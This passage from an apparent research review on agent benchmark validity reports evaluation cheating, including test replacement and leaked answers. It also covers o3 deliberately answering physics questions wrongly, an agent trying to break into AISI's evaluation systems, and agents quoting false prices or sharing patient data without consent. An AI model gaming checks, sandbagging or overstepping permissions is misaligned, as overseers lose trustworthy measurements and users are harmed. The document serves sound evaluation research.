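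The effect on scores can be large. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reports in its *Background* on evaluation cheating that when Scale AI, which tests models, blocked its agents from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Answers can also leak from the test environment. CAISI discovered that a configuration file for one of its hacking exercises accidentally contained the solution, and that agents had found it.

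### Reward hacking and how often agents try it

Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing a single job. The benchmark kept its tests on a file system that the agent could write to. A password stopped the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so it could swap in a test that always passes. They did not show that any published score was obtained this way.

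Hamin and Edelman of CAISI used a model-based tool to search logs from its past evaluations for cheating, and people then checked each successful case. They define cheating as any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built. They separate solution contamination, in which the agent gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

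| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of runs that passed this way (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code that suits only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashing the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

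The rates are low, but they average over models that behaved very differently. All five runs that CAISI found overfitting to SWE-bench Verified's tests came from one model, o4-mini. They raised its score on 498 tasks by about one percentage point, which could matter in a close comparison. The CVE-Bench figure comes from only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so it depends heavily on which tasks CAISI included.

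Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a puzzle has been solved, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect on grading because the harness restores the tests first.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a similar experience at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An automated monitor checked AISI's hacking exercises for actions that were out of scope or against the rules, and it found attempts by every model. In one exercise, which staff had accidentally made impossible, the model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI also reviews its published capability results by hand and knows of no successful cheating that remains in them.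 A high rate of attempts therefore doesn't have to inflate scores if evaluators check the results for cheating.

### From an available shortcut to an inflated score

A shortcut may sit in a benchmark for years without affecting anyone's score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, set out what an auditor has to establish before calling a score inflated. A benchmark has protocol validity, in their terms, if agents can't succeed without the intended ability. The protocol includes everything that the agent can see or change, the feedback it gets and the way the grader awards credit. When protocol validity fails, it fails in three steps:

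expose → exploit → mislead

The benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the score misleads people who take it as evidence of the intended ability.

One case comes from AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks. In this task, the agent designs a sorting network for 16 values, using as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons that puts any input in order, swapping two values whenever they are in the wrong order. The task is meant to test the agent's ability to search for a good design.

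- Expose: the task's own materials identify a known optimum with 60 comparisons, and the design is public.
- Exploit: the agent submitted that design, and its log has no sign of any search.
- Mislead: the grader gave it the full reward of 1.0, which counts as success at searching.

The grader made no mistake, since the network does sort 16 values in 60 comparisons. The agent broke no rule either.

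An auditor who skipped a step would often wrongly conclude that a run's score was inflated. In another AutoLab task, the agent had to write a fast procedure for joining two tables of data, and the environment stored the expected results where the agent could have read them. The agent wrote a real join without reading them, so the score is valid, though the task needs fixing. An agent might also read a hidden file without using it, or copy hidden answers and get no credit for them. Both would be suspicious, but neither would have raised the score.

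Shao and colleagues allow one exception. In WildClawBench, an agent read a book chapter it had to summarize, then stopped without writing anything, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks. They count this as misleading, although the agent exploited nothing and the full marks were an ordinary grader error.

The size of the inflation is the Mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. G cannot be calculated for the sorting network because nobody gave the agent a comparable problem with no public answer. Shao and colleagues found five cases with a usable comparison, all scored from 0 to 1.

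| Case | Shortcut | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Grader credits an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | Loophole in the scoring procedure | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Repeated feedback reveals the hidden targets | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery | Order of the variables gives away the answer | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Agent finds the paper behind the question | 0.447 |

In the causal discovery case, the agent had to work out from data which variables influence which. The benchmark happened to list causes before their effects, and a method that assumed this order scored 0.639, up from 0.018. The code looked legitimate because methods in this field normally make assumptions about structure. Only someone who knew how the benchmark generated its data could see the problem.

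These five gaps of roughly 0.45 to 1.00 show how much scores can be inflated on a particular task, but they can't be averaged into a typical figure. The causal discovery case was a deliberate probe, and the two EdgeBench figures come from the benchmark's developers. The Frontier Science gap is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). Runs that found the paper may have differed in other ways, so a rerun with the paper blocked would be stronger evidence.

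### An audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues also applied their method to 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks. Software picked out suspicious moments in each log, and GPT-5.5 judged whether the evidence supported each step. A final check confirmed that every event or file GPT-5.5 had cited was in the records.

Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks, had the highest rate, with problems in 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%). In most of these runs, the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. The two models tested, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6, had similar rates (65.0% and 69.7%), which suggests that the benchmark is mainly at fault.

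AutoLab's rate is almost the same, at 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%), but it counts every task with an available shortcut, whether or not the agent used it. The 24 include the table join, where the agent did honest work, and at least two more where the auditors found no sign that the agent had used the shortcut. So two-thirds of AutoLab's tasks need repair, but a smaller share of its scores are inflated.

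Rates for the other benchmarks ranged from 0% to 21.7%. For five of the 15, including SWE-bench Verified, the team had chosen runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't represent the benchmarks as a whole. Five sets, totaling 820 runs, had no problems. Four of the five came from internal test suites, which outsiders can't easily check.

The judge agreed with people on all 21 runs in one test, including runs where an agent had read a hidden file but not used it. It did less well on a harder test of 53 Frontier Science runs. People had labeled 38 of these as transcription, and the judge caught 29 (a recall of 0.76). It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had derived the answer, so 29 of its 31 flags were correct (a precision of 0.94).

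Since the judge missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, 67% is probably too low for Frontier Science. Rogan and Gladen's correction would raise it to about 84%, but 12 honest runs are far too few to make that estimate reliable. The judge also did not flag three runs in which the agent used no tools and answered from memory. The auditors had put memorized answers outside the scope of this test, so the audit provides little evidence about training contamination.

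### Does a win by any route count?

Some people would object that all this is too fussy, and that an agent clever enough to beat the test is a capable agent. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The agent produced the result that the task asked for.
2. An agent can't produce a result without having some ability that is sufficient to produce it.
3. Finding a route that the designers overlooked can take as much skill as the intended one, or more.
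4. In real work, people care about results and happily let their colleagues look things up.
5. So a pass by any route is evidence of ability, and counting it as a failure understates what the agent can do.

The way evaluators score cheating can change a result substantially. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours for the same runs, well beyond what METR thinks its tasks can measure.

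Premise 1 is false for much reward hacking. An agent that replaces SWE-Lancer's tests has not fixed the customer's software. Premise 3 is true of some shortcuts, but the do-nothing agent needed no skill. Evidence on whether better models find more shortcuts is mixed. CAISI cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more, while AISI saw no clear trend with capability in its own exercises.

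Premise 2 is true, but it only establishes that the agent has *some* ability. People run benchmarks to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a pass helps with that only if the agent could succeed the same way there. As CAISI points out, a programmer with a new bug can't look ahead to see how somebody else fixed it, so an agent that passed SWE-bench Verified by reading the later code has shown a skill that won't help with new bugs. For the same reason, CAISI judges shortcuts by the evaluator's intent rather than by whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule, since an innocent shortcut makes the prediction just as unreliable. Shortcuts also make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions scores lower than an equally able one that doesn't.

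The objection holds when the agent will have the same route available in real use. Programmers routinely consult documentation, and a company that wants to know how well an agent will do with web access should test it with web access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic condition for finding the upper limit of what a model can do. CAISI staff had previously forbidden agents on CVE-Bench to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, but they later decided that downloading the target's source code was acceptable because human researchers would do it too.

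A pass also supports the claim when the claim is broad enough to include the shortcut. An agent that crashes a server without exploiting the vulnerability being tested has not shown that it can exploit that vulnerability, but it has shown that it can take the server offline, which is worrying. An evaluator who discarded such runs when assessing the broader claim would understate the danger.

A cheating run doesn't show that the agent lacked the ability, because it might have managed the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. METR's estimate of 11.3 hours, which counts cheating runs as failures, could therefore be too low. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because no data remained for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

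### How to detect unearned passes

The easiest check is to run one agent that does nothing and another that acts at random, and report their scores alongside the others. Neither needs a model. The checklist from Zhu and colleagues includes this check, but neither OSWorld nor KernelBench had reported such a baseline. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive psychology experiments, has a script that presses random valid keys. In an early round, random responding passed some of the benchmark's measures too easily, so its developers tightened, replaced or dropped them. The script still averages about 31 on the final composite score, so an agent that scores 40 is only about 9 points above random responding.

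If evaluators suspect a particular shortcut, they can remove it and run the same agent again. The drop in score, G, estimates how much the agent relied on the shortcut, but G will be too large if the change also removes something the agent needs for legitimate work. For example, the most common use of the internet in CAISI's logs was installing software packages, so an agent without a connection may fail because it lacks a package. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but for hacking exercises it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

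Checking for memorized answers requires fresh tasks, written after the model's training and kept private. A large drop in scores from old tasks to new ones suggests memorization, but the new tasks could also be harder. Running models too old to have seen either set helps check for this. New tasks can also leak answers in the same way as old ones. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that traced a SWE-bench Pro task to the public code change it was based on and copied the files.

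Finally, someone should read the logs of surprising passes. An agent may have found a shortcut if it solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, or if it finishes too fast to have done the work. In one of Shao and colleagues' probes, a program returned a stored answer in about 0.009 milliseconds instead of doing the computation. Before release, *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tries each new medical task on several leading agents, reviews the logs, and sends the task back for redesign if an agent has found an unintended way to pass. CAISI found that models used as reviewers were better at spotting shortcuts when they had the intended solution to compare against.

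Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often their written reasoning didn't mention it. Evaluators can get firmer evidence by including tasks that have no legitimate solution, such as a coding task whose tests contradict its instructions. An agent can pass such a task only by taking a shortcut.

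## When an agent fails for reasons other than lack of ability

Shortcuts can make an agent look more able than it is. Under-elicitation, in which poor test conditions make it look less able, is most damaging to claims that an agent lacks an ability. Before a failure can support such a claim, the evaluator has to show that an agent with the ability would have passed.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent can carry out some attack, and an agent without the ability would always fail the test. If a capable agent would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that this one is capable from 50% to about 5% (0.05 / 1.05). If faults in the test would make a capable agent fail half the time, the same failure lowers it only to 33% (0.5 / 1.5). More attempts don't necessarily help, since even the best agent will fail an impossible task every time.

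### What can hold an agent back

An agent can fail because a task is impossible or too vague to have one right answer. τ-bench's airline setting has both kinds of task. Two of its tasks involve cancelling a reservation whose date has already passed. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) judged 31 of the 50 customer instructions too vague. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card", when the grader accepts only one of them.

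Tasks can also break after release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. Its makers reviewed the tasks thoroughly before publishing them, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found faults in 28. In 12 of those, something the task relied on outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page.

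An agent can also fail because its tools are missing or broken. In one airline task, the tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changes the price but not the cabin. Kirgis and colleagues also describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which researchers at the AI lab Transluce raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. In many evaluations, tool errors occur in more than half of the failed runs. Not all of these failures reflect under-elicitation, because an agent that misuses a working tool has shown a real weakness.

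The benchmark and the scaffold may also give the agent conflicting instructions. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the benchmark's instructions were to abstain when appropriate, but the scaffold's prompt encouraged the agent to return as much context as possible. An agent that followed the scaffold's prompt lost points for not following the benchmark's instructions.

Time limits cause many failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, more than half of failed runs ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points lower in the Terminus-2 scaffold than in OpenAI's Codex. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, so the model had been slower in Terminus-2 but not much less able. A time limit can also change which tasks an agent seems best at. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested how well an agent could write new tasks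 modeled on three existing benchmarks. The agent did best on one benchmark when given 45 minutes and best on another when given 180.

Refusals are a problem when the scoring counts them as failures, as in the AISI cybersecurity evaluation described earlier. Whether they should count depends on the claim. A refusal is a real result if the claim is about what a public product will do for an ordinary user, but it provides almost no information about what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. The models tested in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. AISI points out that this does not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on.

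Finally, a model may do badly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. In that test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that scoring too high on physics questions would count against it and that it should answer incorrectly. Better tools and longer time limits don't correct for this. A low score from a model that may have a reason to do badly is weak evidence that it can't do better.

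### The airline tasks, re-examined

Kirgis and colleagues looked for under-elicitation in τ-bench's airline setting, using runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first read logs from tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used what they found to help write a step-by-step procedure for two judging models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the judge checked whether the agent had followed the written policy and a reasonable reading of the customer's request. If it had, the judge looked for a fault in the task that explained the failure. The researchers then checked every task by hand and found 25 of the 50 faulty.

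| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the airline's policy | 9 | The key cancels a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | A date of birth in the key differs from the one in the database |

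The manual check mattered because between a quarter and a third of each model's flags were wrong. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Sonnet flagged 33, and each model caught at least 23 of the 25 faulty tasks.

When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (success on all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by about half.

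The score nearly doubled because the number of tasks halved. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10.0, so the agents dependably solved about ten tasks both before and after. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never passed five times in a row would have had the same effect, even if those tasks had been hard but fair. The increase therefore isn't independent evidence that the tasks were faulty. That claim rests on the researchers' reading of the tasks.

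The search also concentrated on failures, so it was less likely to find faulty tasks that agents passed. The 25 remaining tasks are also a somewhat different test. In 13 of them the customer pushes for an exception to the policy, and any remaining task that an agent can pass by doing nothing is now worth 4 percentage points instead of 2. The 40.0% is a fair score for the smaller test, but we can't infer from it what the agents would have scored on 50 sound tasks.

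Cuadron and colleagues provide better evidence on that. They had already audited the same tasks, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. Cuadron's team found 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which are among the 25 that Kirgis's team found. The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks and disagree on nine, which is decent agreement (about 0.64 after correcting for chance) but leaves the status of those nine unsettled.

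Instead of removing tasks, Cuadron and colleagues repaired them. They corrected answer keys, added detail to the customers' instructions and let the grader accept more than one valid solution. These are average success rates over three runs, so they aren't comparable with pass^5:

| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
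| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 passed about 17 more tasks per run, which a smaller denominator can't explain, and moved from last place to first. The fuller instructions may have made the tasks easier than their designers intended, but that is unlikely to account for most of the 34-point rise.

Repairing the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench also produced uneven gains. Some agents' scores rose by more than 10 points, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and a repair makes little difference to an agent that couldn't have done the task anyway. Faulty tasks therefore tend to hide the most ability in the strongest agents, and claims of inability are usually about those agents.

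Princeton HAL's benchmark page for the original airline tasks now has a notice that 24 of the 50 tasks have known issues, and the leaderboard uses the other 26 for its main results. The maintainers of Yao and colleagues' benchmark released corrected task sets in March 2026 as τ³-bench.

### Scores that rise with the budget

Evaluators usually cap the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that an agent may use on a task. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with budgets far above the usual ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Folkerts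 and colleagues that found the same pattern, also up to 50 million tokens, in attacks with many steps.

Long tasks suffer most from a cap. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens that an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. (This horizon uses a success rate of 80%, not 50%.)

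*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with larger budgets on tasks outside cybersecurity. The gains varied a lot.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
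| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain differed widely between models. The agents could submit up to 999 answers and got credit for the best one. In half the runs, they learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but much less so for an exam question.

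Other experiments have found that extra tokens do not always improve results much. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent assigned to improve another model used about 14 million extra tokens for a gain of one problem on a mathematics competition, which could have been luck. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on the Cybench hacking puzzles rose with the budget, but a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive security work. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026), extra computation had almost no effect when GPT-5.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck, but extra information still helped. An evaluator who only raises the token limit may therefore miss much of an agent's ability.

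An agent's own behavior can also cause it to fail under a token cap. When researchers lifted a 5-million-token cap in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), some agents did better, but many still fell short. No increase in the cap would have helped one agent, which had submitted a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

### A danger threshold at two budgets

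AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer tests the model at 2 million tokens, gets 5% and announces that the model is below the threshold.

If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, AISI's two figures lie on this line, where B is the budget in millions of tokens:

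score = 5 + 17.9 × log₁₀(B / 2)

The budget grows 25-fold, from 2 million to 50 million tokens, so the slope is the 25-point rise divided by log₁₀(25). At 20 million tokens, ten times the original budget, the score is 22.9%, which is above the threshold. The score crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens.

The model is the same at both token budgets, and the larger budget isn't expensive. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The developer's announcement was accurate for a 2-million-token test, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what an attacker could do with the model.

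### How much effort is enough?

Developers can reasonably reply that no evaluator or attacker has an unlimited budget. If a failure counts as evidence of inability only after evaluators have tried every possible scaffold and used every token they can afford, nobody can show that a model is unable to do something. Large budgets also waste money on runs that would never succeed.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very small token budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the low point. This is a sensible way to find an economical budget, but stopping there is risky when testing whether an agent is unable to do a task, because a determined attacker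 may be willing to pay more than the lowest cost per success.

A more general solution is to state the test conditions in the claim. No test can establish that a model cannot carry out an attack. A developer could instead write that the model failed all ten attempts at each task with its safeguards off, 50 million tokens per attempt, and a named scaffold that two engineers had spent a week improving. That supports a conclusion about attackers with similar or fewer resources. Stating the conditions also lets readers judge when the conclusion is becoming outdated, since tokens get cheaper and scaffolds improve.

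McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets. Scores at high budgets are relevant to well-funded attackers, and scores at low budgets indicate how cheaply someone with few resources could get a result.

### How to spot under-elicitation

If every agent fails a task, evaluators should check whether the task is broken before calling it hard. Running the benchmark's reference solution is an easy first check. On Terminal-Bench, this found every task that had broken because of outside changes. It won't reveal a wrong answer key, because the reference solution and the key usually share the mistake, so someone also has to check the task against its rules.

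A task may also be faulty if stronger agents do worse on it than weaker ones. Cuadron and colleagues found an airline task whose answer key includes a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted neither, so an agent must break the policy to pass. But AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a worse result from a stronger agent is mainly a reason to read the logs, not proof that the task is faulty.

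For budgets, evaluators can check whether the score was still rising when the runs stopped. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The result, g, is the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the trend continued. They treat a g below 1 as weak growth. In the threshold example, the model would have scored about 0% at 1 million tokens and 5% at 2 million, so g is about 17. The developer could have calculated this from the runs it already had and seen that 5% was only a lower bound. Even 50 million tokens may be too few, since g was still above 1 at that budget for all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's hacking tasks.

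A flat curve is less informative than a rising one. The agent may have reached the limit of its ability, but the curve will also be flat if the model refuses the task or lacks a tool it needs.

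## What is lost when only the final result is scored

An agent's score leaves out how the agent reached its result, even when the task is sound, the tools work, the token budget is ample, and a correct result is graded as correct. Kirgis and colleagues use the term "outcome-only evaluation" for benchmarks that check whether the final output matches the expected one and report how many runs pass. Most agent benchmarks work this way because it is simple and easy to do at scale.

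### Two runs with the same database

In one airline task, a customer named Omar Rossi wants to upgrade a Newark-to-Chicago flight from basic economy to economy, put the booking in his name and add three bags. Suppose an agent looks up the current fares, tells him the upgrade costs $209, gets his agreement and makes the changes. The final database matches the expected one, and the run scores 1.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a run in which Mistral-Large-3 handled the same request differently. The agent estimated the upgrade at $69 without looking up the fares, and Rossi agreed to pay $69 from his gift card. The booking tool then charged $209, which the agent mentioned only in its summary after the booking. This run also scores 1 because both databases contain the same flights, passenger, bags and charge. Neither database records the price that Rossi agreed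 to.

Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that ends in the correct final state even though the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user on the way.

Scoring only the final result can also miss actions taken in the wrong order. In one τ²-bench airline task, the policy requires the agent to upgrade a basic-economy booking before changing its flights. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a rule-checking program that blocked an agent from changing the flights first. The benchmark's own grader doesn't check the order. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents in the shop setting made three address changes in a forbidden order, and all three runs received full marks.

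Outcome-only scoring misses rule breaches that don't change the final result, such as quoting a false price, acting without confirmation or skipping an identity check. It does catch some others. If an agent cancels a booking it should have left alone, the final database is wrong and the run fails.

### Checking the procedure as well as the result

Cao and colleagues developed procedure-aware evaluation to find these breaches. It sorts everything an agent does into reading (looking something up), writing (changing the database) and communicating (sending a message), then checks whether these actions are consistent with one another and with the company's policy.

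| Check | What has to match | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | What the tools returned and what the agent reported | The tools list a regular member, but the agent tells a human colleague that she is a Gold member |
| Policy faithfulness | The written policy and what the agent said about it | The agent describes a 48-hour free cancellation window that doesn't exist |
| Policy compliance | The written policy and what the agent did | The agent sends a refund to a different payment method without asking again |
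| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did and what it did | The customer accepts a transfer to a human colleague, and the agent never makes it |

Two further conditions concern how well the agent served the customer. Intent adherence requires it to respect the customer's stated wishes, and question fulfilment requires it to answer every direct question or explain why it can't. Each condition is worth 1 if the agent met it throughout the run and 0 otherwise. Multiplying all six by the benchmark's own verdict gives a stricter measure of success:

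gated success = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfilment

A single breach of any kind therefore reduces a run's score to 0.

### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the shop and airline tasks, with four attempts per task. GPT-4.1 simulated the customers. GPT-5 judged the six conditions using the full transcript, the policy and the task's expected solution, and had to identify the turn in which each failure occurred. The arrows show how the scores changed once the six conditions were included in the scoring.

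| Measure | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, success rate | 79% → 58% | 61% → 27% | 68% → 16% |
| Shop, pass^4 | 58% → 24% | 31% → 4% | 46% → 3% |
| Airline, success rate | 60% → 44% | 48% → 30% | 40% → 9% |
| Airline, pass^4 | 44% → 18% | 28% → 6% | 18% → 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and setting. In the shop setting, Mistral was 7 points ahead of Kimi on the ordinary score but 11 points behind on the gated score.

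GPT-5's breaches in the shop were concentrated on particular tasks. About 73% of its successful runs there were clean. If the clean runs had been spread at random, about 29% of the tasks it solved four times out of four would have been clean all four times (0.73⁴). Requiring clean runs lowered its pass^4 from 58% to 24%, so the actual share was about 41% (24/58).

The models also failed in different ways. Kimi's errors were mostly misstating or breaking the policy, while Mistral often invented prices and flight details. GPT-5's most common error was taking actions the policy didn't allow.

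To test the judge, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it had flagged as corrupt. They agreed with it on 124, or between 93.8% and 95.2% for each model, so false positives can explain only a small part of the result. They didn't do the same for the runs it hadn't flagged, so the number of breaches it missed is unknown. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, and if it missed more breaches in those, this check wouldn't have shown that.

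Some of the upheld cases are really failed tasks. One customer asked to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, but Kimi stopped at the wrong booking and transferred him to a human without finding the right one. The run passed because the correct response was to leave the database unchanged, which is also how the do-nothing agent earned its 38%. An answer key that contradicts the policy, like those that Kirgis and colleagues found in nine of the original airline tasks, would also produce corrupt successes, because an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. The range of 27% to 78% therefore reflects some faults in the benchmark as well as bad conduct by agents.

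Newer models have since replaced all three of these, so the percentages don't describe current agents.

### Do the broken rules matter?

The gated score treats every breach alike. In one run, Kimi told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. In another, it said that basic-economy bookings can't be modified, without adding that the customer could upgrade first. Both runs score 0, though the first mistake could leave the customer waiting six hours at an airport.

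*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that checks agent logs automatically. One language model extracts explicit rules from the agent's instructions, and a set of judging models checks each log against them. Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 runs of τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score in 58 of its runs, and AgentPex found at least one procedural breach in 48 of those 58 (83%).

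Many of these breaches were probably harmless. Of the 723 that AgentPex counted across all of Claude's runs, 449 (62%) broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In another 11, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, as when it correctly added $248 and $259. Claude also failed 30 times to look up a record again after changing it. Skipping this check could matter if a tool fails silently, but in the airline run that Sharma and colleagues analyze in detail, the requirement came from a plan AgentPex had generated, not from the airline's policy.

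Other breaches were plainly serious. Seven times, o4-mini went ahead with account changes without verifying the customer's identity. Counting the runs with at least one breach gives this the same weight as a message sent at the wrong moment. Sharma and colleagues don't break down the 48 perfect-score runs by rule, so the share with a serious breach is unknown.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides better evidence because its rules are harder to dismiss. It turns 47 real patient-advocacy cases into simulations in which an agent arranges care with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Each time the agent acts, a program checks whether the agent has permission, whether it has evidence for the facts it uses, and whether the case prohibits the action. No model grades the agent, although a language model translates the agent's requests into operations that the program can check.

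The 14 models tested, including Claude Opus 5, several versions of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those runs (28%), the agent broke at least one rule. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 81.6% to 52.5% when success also required following the rules. This put it level with Grok 4.6, which had reached the outcomes in only 66.0% of its runs. Among runs that reached every outcome, the share with a broken rule rose from 11% in the easiest group of cases to 45% in the hardest.

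The most common fault was acting without permission, usually the patient's. In one run, a patient who needed a mobility scooter allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact his primary care office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said he had consented, although he had never authorized any contact with that clinic.

Successful runs with a breach took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those without one, so these agents were not taking shortcuts to save time. When a model missed a permission in one case, it usually missed one again on another attempt at the same case.

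*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of regulated customer service, reports a much higher rate of corrupt success. Of 582 runs with the correct outcome, 466 (80%) failed the checks on procedure. In one bank task, the agent must tell a customer who disputes a payment that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. The dispute looks the same in the bank's records whether or not the agent gives this notice. But any failed check, however minor, fails the run. The gap between 28% and 80% therefore depends partly on what each benchmark counts as a breach, and neither figure is a general rate of corrupt success.

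### When evaluators disagree about the same run

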